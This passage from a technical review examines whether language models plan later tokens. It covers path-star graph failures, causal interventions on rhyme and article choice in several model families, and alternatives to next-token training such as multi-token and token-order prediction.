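Monea and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to separating the two jobs, but their controls suggest that separation has a smaller effect. One control had the same extra step of computation, but its lasting states were those at the dummy tokens, so those states had to do both jobs. At the largest size, this version achieved 0.048 of the 0.068 improvement, or about 70%. Separation added another 0.02 or so at each size. This is close to the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 gained when it could ignore later positions, although the two experiments measure different things. Competition between the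 jobs seems real but small in models of this size.

### Incentive and learnability

None of this explains the path-star failure, because the lookahead that the task requires helps predict the very next token. Tracing the path back from the goal lowers the loss on the leading node, which comes right after the start, so the direct part of the gradient already rewards looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge this when they note that the cheat cannot fit the leading node, so the loss on that node might eventually force the model to find the true solution.

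The failing networks also seem to learn from later losses. The loss covered only the answer, so positions in the edge list were not trained to predict their own next tokens. But a transformer would normally have to join the two ends of each edge at those positions to use the Clever Hans cheat. GPT-Mini learned the cheat from random starting parameters, so it must have learned to process the edges usefully from losses on the answer.

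These networks lack a learnable route to the solution because the first two of the path-star task's three lookups bring no improvement. On the sine task, by contrast, training can build up the solution piece by piece. Each of the ten sines has a variance of about 0.5, so their sum has a variance of about 5. If a network computes one sine correctly and predicts the average for the others, its squared error falls from about 5 to 4.5, and each further sine reduces it again.

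A stronger incentive does not provide the missing steps. Networks trained only on the leading node still guessed, even though nothing else counted toward the loss. Frydenlund's nearer goals, which reward shorter traces, did help, although the objective was the same. He calls it an open question why a single target is so hard to learn from.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim concerns whether training can find a computation that the loss already rewards, so it is neither refuted by finding pre-caching in language models nor supported by finding breadcrumbs. In ordinary text, the loss may also reward preparation for later tokens only weakly. For example, the best prediction of the first clue in a detective story takes into account every possible culprit and the clues that would fit each one. But a model can predict the clue almost as well just by learning which clues are common at the start of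 such stories, so its loss on that clue may give it little reason to work out how the story could end.

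## Whether trained language models settle on later words before writing earlier ones

Some text gives a model reason to choose a later word early. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, and the second line of a rhyming couplet has to lead to a word that rhymes with the end of the first line. Researchers have used such cases to look for latent planning, in which an internal representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words leading to it. Finding information about the later word inside the model is not enough to show latent planning.

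### What decoding can show

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, measured how much information a single hidden state carries about tokens beyond the next one. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" from one layer and used it to replace the state at the end of an unrelated prompt. If GPT-J then wrote "New York City", the copied state must have carried that information. The method worked best when the unrelated prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to bring the information out.

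With this trained prompt, they recovered GPT-J's prediction for the token after next about 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. The comparison matters because GPT-J's input already included the tokens in between, such as "New" when it predicted "York". Pal and colleagues tested only places in the text where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favored predictable phrases. Accuracy was 95% where the model was more than 90% confident and 26% where its confidence was below 30%.

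The state at "in" therefore contains information about "York", but GPT-J need not have chosen "York" to choose "New". A representation of the city would help predict both words, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis suggests. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a simpler counterexample. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

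A probe can also infer its target from other information in the state. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models*, networks trained to find paths encode correct paths that they do not take. In a network trained by next-token prediction, the states before the answer contained 7.6 times as much information about such a path as about an unrelated one on short problems, but only 1.45 times as much on long problems. On the long problems, a network trained by multi-token prediction had a ratio of 1.82 and was more accurate (85% against 60%).

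*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how a similar result could arise without any representation of the other path. If there are only two candidate paths, a probe that can read which one the model will take can identify the other by elimination. To rule this out, Sion built pairs of small symbolic worlds in which the model's choice and the representations of the candidates stayed the same, while the correct answer about the unchosen path changed. A probe that relied only on the unchanged parts could be right at most half the time. Sion's probe was right 52.1% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. A more sensitive probe might have found a representation of the unchosen path, so Sion does not conclude that the model lacked one.

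Information about later text in a model's state may also be available to anyone who reads the text so far. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on stories written by four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Another language model marked the main events in 2,000 stories and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world. Probes of the writing model's state at the end of one event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type was. However, they clearly outperformed both of the main predictors that used only the text for just the next event, where their advantage in average precision, a score from 0 to 1, was between 0.04 and 0.09.

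Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can read from its internal state. Earlier work had found that a probe could tell from the end of a prompt which animal a model would introduce into a story. Hanna and Ameisen reproduced this in Llama-3 8B, where the probe's F1 score was 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. They then replaced the model's state at the last token of the prompt, in all layers at once, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In each of the models they tested, the output switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The state at the last token therefore had little effect on which animal the model chose, although the model could have recovered the original animal from the rest of the prompt, which the swap left intact.

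### Changing the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku by changing its representation of a later word. In their main example, the prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

They broke the model's internal states into features, much as Rofin and colleagues did with Gemma 2. At the line break, before the model had started writing the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features in turn activated features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more likely.

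When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, which also changed the words leading up to the last one. When they suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, "green" became a likely last word, although it does not rhyme with "grab it". The same change had no effect at any other token they tried.

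The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night". Mentioning a meadow makes "green" fit, which suggests that the model chose earlier words to suit the ending. Other lines fitted less well, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% figure covers only the last word, not how well the rest of the line led up to it.

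The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed the features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. The study provides good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not that it usually does. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the detailed evidence comes from a few examples from a closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

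In May 2026, Anthropic reported a similar observation in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its new method, the natural language autoencoder, is again a form of decoding, and turns an internal state into a written explanation. For a couplet, the explanations indicated that the model planned to end its line with "rabbit". Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Anthropic did change the model's output in specific examples by editing the explanations, but that the explanations can contain false claims.

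### Criteria for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the two effects seen in Haiku into a definition. Given an input of n tokens, a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept t that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, for some k > 1.
- Backward planning: the representation causes the model to write a context that suits t.

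The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between preparing a later word and using it to choose the words before it. If a model already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, the model is planning forward. But it can predict "is" without knowing which city comes next, so the representation probably plays no part in producing "is".

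Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had proposed criteria that a partly automated procedure can check. Let yₙ be the next token and yₘ a later one. A feature at an earlier position counts as planning for yₘ if it meets both of these conditions:

- Future-token encoding: when the feature's direction passes through the model's output layer, yₘ is among the top-ranked tokens.
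- Precursor influence: subtracting a multiple of that direction, and letting the model write the text again, changes yₙ, changes at least one token between yₙ and yₘ, and removes yₘ.

They set aside cases in which yₘ already appears in the prompt or the intervention produces nonsense.

Removing a word is weaker evidence than replacing it with a chosen one. Once the next token has changed, the text may continue in a way that no longer fits yₘ, whatever the feature represented. The first condition is meant to guard against this, but it is only a form of decoding. When Anthropic added "green", the line ended in "green", which is harder to explain as a side effect.

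Maar and colleagues also require forward and backward planning, and they measure backward planning by whether the earlier words make the planned word more likely. *Where's the Plan?* examines only where in the model one has to intervene to change the rhyme. The table compares the four sets of criteria.

| Work | Effect on the later word | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | The representation causes it | The representation causes words that suit it |
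| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing the feature removes it | At least two tokens before it change |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes it to a chosen rhyme or answer | They make the planned rhyme or answer more likely |
| *Where's the Plan?* | Swapping a state changes it to another rhyme | None required |

### How "accountant" leads to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen applied their definition to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to complete descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer here is "an accountant", so the model has to consider the noun before writing the article. Of the 458 descriptions, 105 required "an".

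Every model correctly produced "a" more than 80% of the time. The two smallest never produced "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model correctly produced it more than 80% of the time. When given the correct article, the 8-billion-parameter model produced the intended noun more than 80% of the time, so an inability to find the noun does not fully explain the smaller models' failures.

In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero, the probability of a correct "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in examples the models had got wrong, the probability rose, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Changing the same number of random features did not help. The planning features made almost no difference when the correct article was "a",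 perhaps because the models favor "a" anyway.

A simpler explanation is that the feature for "accountant" raises the probability of "an" directly because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through other features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, and then it would not need to plan. This is less plausible in their second task, where "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" has to continue with "is 1". The smallest models calculated the number correctly but wrote "are" before it. Models with 8 billion parameters or more wrote "is", partly because of planning features for the number.

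The results only partly carried over to other languages. In Spanish, where the article depends on the gender of the noun, no model correctly produced the feminine "la" more than 60% of the time, and changing the planning features had little effect. Chinese has measure words that depend on the noun after them, much as English uses "loaf" for bread. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped planning features between ten Chinese sentences, the models wrote the measure word that matched the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did better.

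In all these tasks, the model plans only one word beyond the next. Knowing the noun helps the model predict the next token, so training can reward this planning without pre-caching.

### Rhymes that arrive near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen used couplets to test whether the same models plan over a longer distance. They took 985 first lines written by Qwen-3 32B and had each model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as rhymes.

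The larger models showed little sign of planning when they began the second line, and mostly used the rhyme only late in the line. Features that activate near the end of a line of poetry directed attention back to the end of the first line. The models then retrieved features for the rhyme sound, which led to a rhyming word. Strengthening the end-of-line signal early made models larger than 0.6 billion parameters produce a rhyme more than two words too soon.

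Researchers tested for forward planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthening those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a moderate rate given that they normally rhymed only about 60% of the time. The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme, and in the two largest models it changed them more than random sampling did.

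But those words did not make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered lines, then had the model complete each line while they still steered the model towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often. Without steering, the model completed the altered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. By their definition, the models planned forward but showed no strong sign of planning backward.

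The researchers did find hints of planning over a few words. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word was active before the model reached that word. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers also strengthened such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. In the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to it. Smaller models did worse.

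### The last word and the line break

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 versions of Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten families of rhymes, they averaged the model's internal state at the end of 85 first lines. They then steered the model from one rhyme to another by adding the vector

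v = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the old rhyme)

to the state in one layer at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

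One test for backward planning is to remove the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then have the model supply the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, the model has no first line to rhyme with, so a word such as "trick" should appear more often than usual only if the remaining words lead towards it. In all 23 models tested, the intended rhyme appeared more often than chance, and lines steered towards a new rhyme led to it nearly as often as normal lines led to the original one.

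Most of this evidence concerns a rhyme sound rather than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between the rhyming words "light" and "night", the probability of the target word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

The "a" or "an" effect also appeared in all 23 models. With questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" and "heart", steering at the end of the question changed the noun and shifted the article to match, though it often failed to produce the new noun. In another test, Gemma 3 27B had to say how many keys were left, writing "is" or "are" before the number. When the correct answer was 3, steering towards 1 changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. Adding "is" to the prompt never changed the number to 1, so the steering seems to have altered the planned number as well as the verb. Steering in the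 opposite direction changed the verb in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number, so at least part of the effect on the verb does not come from a planned number.

*Where's the Plan?* examined the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break, especially in the largest model of each family. To test whether the models used this information, the study ran two prompts whose first lines ended in different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear". It then replaced the state at one position in the first run with the state from the second. The table shows how often replacing the state across all layers produced the second rhyme, based on 100 outputs per entry.

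| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only one of the 14 models in which intervening at the line break had a substantial effect. Around layer 30 of 62, the position where an intervention could change the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break. This transfer depended mainly on five attention heads that copy information from one position to the other. Replacing only the information those heads copied changed the rhyme in 57% of outputs, while replacing the entire state at the line break in the best single layer changed it in 63%.

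### Planning in a small model's code

Nainani and colleagues gave Anthropic's carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of the model's features met their criteria for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised the rhyme from the sound and theme of the first line.

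They then examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve, and found planning in some and improvisation in others. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma after the list's name, and the code later used a "1" to select the second element. Without that feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and left out the sorting rule.

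This looks like planning, since the comma makes sense only if something follows it. Another example is less convincing. The task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, for which the model used a formula containing n + 2. The earliest feature for the "2" was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description, about 160 tokens before the formula. Suppressing it made the model try a different, incorrect method. A network has done little processing by the first layer, so the feature may have helped the model understand the task rather than represented a decision to write "2".

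### Why the results disagree

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, while *Where's the Plan?* finds an active planning site at the line break in only one model. The two studies agree where their experiments overlap. Both can change the rhyme at the last word in nearly all the models, and at the line break in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues count the last word as a place where the model represents its plan, but *Where's the Plan?* describes the same behavior as conditioning on a word the model has already read.

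The second description is more cautious. Replacing the state at "fright" with the state at "fear" is close to changing the prompt, and a model that chose its rhyme only at the last moment would respond the same way. An effect at the line break is better evidence, because the information has moved to a position where the model has not yet written a rhyming word. Even there, the model may have stored only the sound. In Haiku, however, the features at the line break stood for particular words, and adding one could make the line end in a word that did not rhyme.

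The disagreement over backward planning probably comes from differences in the tests' sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt when they tested whether the second line led to the new rhyme. With that line present, and in one test with strong steering as well, the rhyme signal could easily hide a small influence from the intervening words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line so that even a slight tendency in those words would show. The two groups also studied different models and changed the rhyme in different ways.

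Their accounts of the mechanism differ less than their conclusions. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually influence the output only near the end of the second line. This resembles the late retrieval in Qwen-3. In both models, the rhyme seems to shape the last few words, as in "bathed in a golden light", more than the whole line.

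Size explains some of the differences, but not all. Planning increased with scale in the Qwen-3 models, and the model that improvised the carrot couplet had only 2 billion parameters. But Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no effect at the line break, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B did show one. Architecture or training must also matter, but none of these studies identifies which difference is responsible.

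### One word ahead, after mostly teacher-forced training

All these models learned mainly by teacher forcing on large amounts of text, so the method does not rule out short-range planning. The instruction-tuned versions were trained further, some of them partly on their own outputs. Maar and colleagues found more planning in tuned models than in base models, and Nainani and colleagues concluded that tuning improves planning that already exists. Hanna and Ameisen found no consistent advantage, as their base models were slightly better at choosing "an" and their tuned models were much better at choosing "is". Tuning changes the training text as well as the method, so these comparisons cannot show whether learning from its own outputs makes a model plan more.

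Hanna and Ameisen, citing Bachmann and Nagarajan, suggest that teacher forcing may reduce the pressure to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" as input. In reinforcement learning, it would have to continue from its own mistake. None of the experiments described here tests this explanation.

The planned item in these studies is usually a single word, number or rhyme sound, and finding it takes little computation. The model can take the rhyme sound from the end of the first line, and a familiar association links "accountant" to its description. But finding the leading node of a path-star graph takes a chain of lookups in an unfamiliar graph. A model may therefore learn to prepare for a rhyme under teacher forcing and still fail to learn the path-star task.

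## Whether the gains carry over to ordinary text and large models

Large models trained with teacher forcing already learn to prepare for a later rhyme or noun, so an alternative is worth its extra computation only if it produces a better or faster model of ordinary text. Most of the evidence from large models concerns multi-token prediction. Teacherless training has been tested on a smaller scale, mainly on artificial tasks.

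### Open-ended tasks

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, ran the closest test of teacherless training outside path-finding. They wanted tasks with many correct answers, like making up a pun. In "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the punchline comes last, but whoever invents the joke has to think of it first. They designed four tasks of this kind:

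- Sibling discovery: the network memorises a graph of 5 parents with 500 children each, and has to write two children of the same parent, followed by the parent.
- Triangle discovery: the network memorises a graph of 999 nodes, and has to write the edges of a triangle in it.
- Circle construction: the network has to write a shuffled list of edges that would form a circle of nine nodes.
- Line construction: the same, but the edges have to form a line.

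A model's score is the number of different answers that follow the rule and do not appear in the training data, divided by the number of answers it generates. If a model generates eight answers, of which three break the rule, two copy training examples and one repeats another answer, its score is 2/8, or 0.25.

Nagarajan and Wu's team expected teacher forcing to do badly on sibling discovery because of a version of the Clever Hans cheat. Once the network has read both children, it can predict the parent by looking up their common neighbor, so predicting the parent no longer trains it to plan. It then has to learn which children are siblings. There are about 1.25 million ordered pairs of siblings but only 2,500 links between parents and children, so learning each pair separately takes far more data than learning the links. However, a network could avoid this by giving siblings similar embeddings,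 much as Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks did with the goal and the leading node. By this argument, the cheat should slow learning rather than cause the complete failure seen on path-star graphs.

Plain teacherless training is a poor fit for tasks with many answers, so Nagarajan and colleagues combined it with teacher forcing, weighting the teacherless loss at 50% on the discovery tasks and 75% on the construction tasks. They also put a different seed, a string of ten random letters, before each training example. In principle, the seed determined the whole answer, as the random inputs of Draxler and colleagues do. At test time, the model generated its answers one token at a time, and new seeds produced varied answers even when it always chose the most probable token.

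The mixed objective raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on all four tasks, and nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks. The model also copied far fewer training examples. It was still able to memorise them, since a teacherless model reproduced them perfectly when given the training seeds. The gains were much smaller or absent with an 86-million-parameter GPT-2. Small networks can learn these tasks from a different objective, though, since diffusion models of similar size did up to five times better than teacher forcing.

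Lookahead explains only part of the improvement. In sibling discovery, putting the parent first removed the need to plan, and teacher forcing did better than it had on the original order. But it still scored far below teacherless training on the original order, and teacherless training improved further when the parent came first. Something else about the objective must help, perhaps its resistance to memorisation. The advantage should shrink as the training set grows, because a teacher-forced network can eventually learn the siblings from examples.

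Nagarajan and colleagues also tried the mixed objective on ordinary text, fine-tuning GPT-2 models to summarise news articles. It consistently raised Rouge scores, which measure overlap with a reference summary. At a given Rouge score, it made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied on one dataset, but results on the other were inconsistent. Random seeds made no difference. The gains were modest, and the article largely determines the summary in this task.

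### Multi-token prediction in large models

Researchers have tested multi-token prediction at much larger scale. In 2024, Gloeckle and colleagues reported that a model with 13 billion parameters solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two tests of writing short programs, than a comparable next-token model. The method became more useful as models grew. Models with four prediction heads could also use them to draft upcoming tokens, which made generation up to three times faster.

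*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* notes that in those experiments the extra heads made small models worse at writing code, and helped only once models reached a size somewhere between 1 and 3 billion parameters. For code, predicting four tokens worked better than predicting eight. The extra heads did not improve even the larger models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and language understanding.

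DeepSeek used the method in a leading model, V3, in December 2024. V3 has one extra head, which drafts the token after next. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main model accepts 85% to 90% of these drafts. Each pass then yields 1.85 to 1.9 tokens on average, and the model generates text 1.8 times faster. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports an acceptance rate of 80% to 90% in practical use.

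DeepSeek also credits the extra head with improving the model itself. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's comparison does not account for the extra training time. With the same total training time, a next-token model could train on more text.

Other developers adopted the method, including NVIDIA for Nemotron 3 and Moonshot for Kimi K3. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that V3 learns to predict only one extra token but has to draft two in use, which makes the second less likely to be accepted. GLM-5 was therefore trained with three extra layers that share one set of parameters. With four drafting steps, it accepted 2.76 tokens on average, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

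### Noise from an uncertain future

Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, found a reason why the extra heads can harm the model they are meant to improve. Suppose an extra head gives the true token a probability of 0.3. The ordinary head predicts the same token a few positions later, after reading the tokens in between, and gives it 0.6. The derivative of the extra head's loss with respect to the true token's score is 0.3 − 1, which splits into two parts:

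0.3 − 1 = (0.3 − 0.6) + (0.6 − 1).

More generally, let p be the extra head's probability for a token and q the ordinary head's probability for the same token. Let x be 1 if the token is the true one and 0 if not. Then

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x).

The first part moves the extra head towards what the model will predict once it has read more. The second part, called the residual, is the ordinary head's remaining error, and much of it is due to chance. If two words are equally likely to come next, the best possible q is 0.5 for each. The residual for each word is then +0.5 or −0.5, depending on which one the author chose. These values average to zero, but each one still changes the parameters.

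Teoh trained models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 31.5 billion tokens of web text. The residual made up about 80% of the extra heads' gradient in the layers they share with the ordinary head. Its signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of its average direction relative to its variation between batches) was 4.1 times lower than the useful part's in the smallest model and 4.6 times lower in the largest. Larger models predict the next token better, so the residual has less real error to correct, but the part due to chance remains.

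Teoh's method, Soft-MTP, removes the residual from the extra heads and the shared layers but keeps it in the output layer, which converts internal states into token scores. The table gives each model's perplexity on web text, then its average accuracy on eight benchmarks. Perplexity measures next-token error, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Next-token training | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP |
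|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 15.23; 47.42% | 15.98; 46.84% | 15.95; 46.91% |
| 332 million | 13.07; 50.79% | 13.60; 50.38% | 13.55; 50.46% |
| 689 million | 11.44; 54.79% | 11.83; 54.47% | 11.72; 55.01% |
| 1.2 billion | 10.57; 56.75% | 10.89; 56.80% | 10.74; 57.31% |

Removing the residual lowered perplexity by 0.03 in the smallest model and 0.15 in the largest, so the noise did more harm as models grew. This is compatible with the finding that larger models benefit more from extra heads. Standard multi-token training started 0.58 points behind next-token training in accuracy but caught up at 1.2 billion parameters, even with the noise.

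Models trained with either multi-token method still predicted the next token of web text less well than models trained the ordinary way. But after further training on math or code with the ordinary loss alone, the largest Soft-MTP model solved 49.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 47.7% for the next-token model. On HumanEval, it solved 43.9% of problems in at least one of 64 attempts, compared with 39.0%. The extra heads reduced training speed, in tokens per second, by about a fifth. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison does not account for this slowdown.

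The noise also suggests why results on path-star graphs may be a poor guide to ordinary text, which is much less predictable. Once a network has learned the Clever Hans cheat on these graphs, the ordinary head predicts every node after the leading one with near certainty. The residual for those nodes is close to zero, and the extra heads receive an almost noiseless signal.

### Faster drafting and better learning

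A drafting head can speed up a model's output without affecting what the model learns. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that replaces V3's jointly trained head with DSpark, a separate drafting module. DeepSeek trains DSpark after pretraining, while the main model is frozen. Both later continue training side by side, but DSpark's gradients never reach the main model, so DSpark cannot make the main model look ahead.

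DSpark drafts five tokens in one pass and uses a small additional component to model how they depend on one another, which addresses the mismatched combinations that independent predictions produce. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), DSpark made a 285-billion-parameter model 2.67 to 3.77 times faster on math and coding tests, while multi-token heads made it 1.80 to 1.93 times faster. On speed alone, these results favor training the drafting module separately. Teoh considers it an open question how well such modules work on a main model that never learned to predict further ahead.

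A model can also do well on benchmarks when its extra head drafts poorly. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji trained models to predict the order of upcoming tokens. At 7 billion parameters, their order head drafted only about 1.5 tokens per pass, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for parallel heads and about 3 for DeepSeek's chained heads. Yet the models trained with the order head did best overall on benchmarks. The models with chained heads drafted fastest but did very badly on math after further training, possibly because of overfitting.

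### Predicting the order of upcoming tokens

Token-order prediction keeps all the true tokens in the input and adds one output layer. At each position, this layer scores every token in the vocabulary by how soon it will next appear. If a token is d positions away and the window has W positions, its target score is W − d. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities also turns these target scores into proportional weights, so each extra position of distance divides a token's weight by e, about 2.72. Tokens that do not appear in the window get no weight.

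In the running example, when the newest input is 4, the remaining path is 9 2 6 7. The target gives 64% of the weight to 9, 24% to 2, 9% to 6 and 3% to 7. The network has to find the later nodes before any of them appear in the input, and it cannot match the target by guessing a path. Like Frydenlund's ranking loss, the target therefore trains the network on shorter traces, which fits the method's success on star graphs.

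Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on up to 104 billion tokens of text. At the largest size, the order head beat next-token training on seven of nine general benchmarks, while parallel multi-token heads did worse than next-token training on seven. The models with parallel heads were at a disadvantage because they had three fewer shared layers, to compensate for the parameters the heads added.

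The gains do not appear to come from better planning. The largest was on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, where accuracy rose from 24.3% to 30.9%. On math and code, where lookahead should matter more, the results at 7 billion parameters were mixed. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 55.6% on GSM8K but fell from 21.7% to 20.4% on MATH, a harder test. A longer window did not consistently help either. In the smallest models, a window of 4 tokens did better than one of 4,096 on four of seven benchmarks. This is unsurprising, because the formula puts about 98% of the weight on the next four tokens if they are all different.

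### Summaries of a longer future

Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, instead trained one extra head to predict a summary of what comes later. The true tokens stay in the input, and the ordinary head still predicts the next token. They compared two kinds of summary.

The simpler one is a bag of words, which lists the tokens that appear in a window after the next token but not their positions. In the running example, when the newest input is 4, the ordinary head predicts 9 and the extra head predicts the set {2, 6, 7}. With this target, a 12-layer transformer perfectly learned graphs with two paths of six or eight nodes. Predicting one additional token was not enough for either graph, and four additional heads were not enough for the larger one.

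The other kind of summary comes from a second language model that reads text from right to left. After reading the future tokens, its internal state contains the information it uses to predict the token just before them. The main model's extra head learns to reproduce this state from past tokens alone. In principle, the summary can leave out details of the future that don't help predict the token before it.

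A longer version of sibling discovery shows why this selection matters. Each text contains several unrelated groups, and each group lists its children before their parent. The bag of words mixes the useful parent with tokens from later groups. With few groups, it made the network learn faster than next-token training did, but this advantage disappeared with more than six. The learned summary helped at every number of groups tested.

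Mahajan and colleagues then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent. ARC contains school science questions, MATH contains competition math problems, and MBPP contains short programming tasks. In the last three columns, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

| Training method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
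|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 71.8 | 53.1 | 71.6 | 34.2 | 65.7 |
| One extra token | 73.6 | 55.2 | 67.8 | 30.9 | 67.2 |
| One extra token, DeepSeek's design | 61.7 | 42.6 | 70.4 | 33.5 | 67.8 |
| Bag of words, window of 12 | 73.7 | 56.2 | 69.9 | 33.1 | 66.9 |
| Bag of words, window of 100 | 66.2 | 45.9 | 71.4 | 33.1 | 67.1 |
| Learned summary | 76.6 | 55.9 | 70.5 | 35.1 | 68.3 |

The learned summary did best overall, though next-token training did slightly better on GSM8K. Using the learned summary roughly doubled the computation, because the right-to-left model was as large as the main one and trained for as long. At 3 billion parameters, DeepSeek's design did better than the learned summary on most tests, so the ranking of methods changed with size.

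The supply of text may matter as much as model size. When the same 8-billion-parameter models made 20 passes over 50 billion unique tokens, every method that predicted more than the next token beat next-token training on average. This resembles the results on sibling discovery, where the extra targets help the network learn more from limited examples. That benefit could become more valuable to developers who run short of new text.

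### Future tokens copied into the training data

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, left the model and the loss almost unchanged and rearranged the data. Their method, Trelawney, copies a piece of later text to an earlier point and puts it between two marker tokens. In the running example, the answer could become

4 (2 6) 9 2 6 7,

where the parentheses stand for the markers. The model trains on this sequence by teacher forcing, except that it does not have to predict the opening marker. Half of the training examples remain in their normal form.

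The model has not yet seen the 9, so it has to trace back from the goal to write the 2 straight after the 4. If the copied piece is only the 6, a single lookup is enough. Varying the copied piece therefore gives the model practice on shorter traces, though the copied piece never includes the leading node.

A Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned to solve graphs with 2, 5 and 20 paths of five nodes perfectly this way. It did so without writing a copied piece first at test time, so the training had improved its choice of the leading node. On graphs with two paths of ten nodes, its accuracy was still 50%, the same as guessing, but rose to 91% when it wrote out part of the path first. The method also raised accuracy on the largest problems in a step-by-step graph algorithm task from 27% to 48% in ordinary generation.

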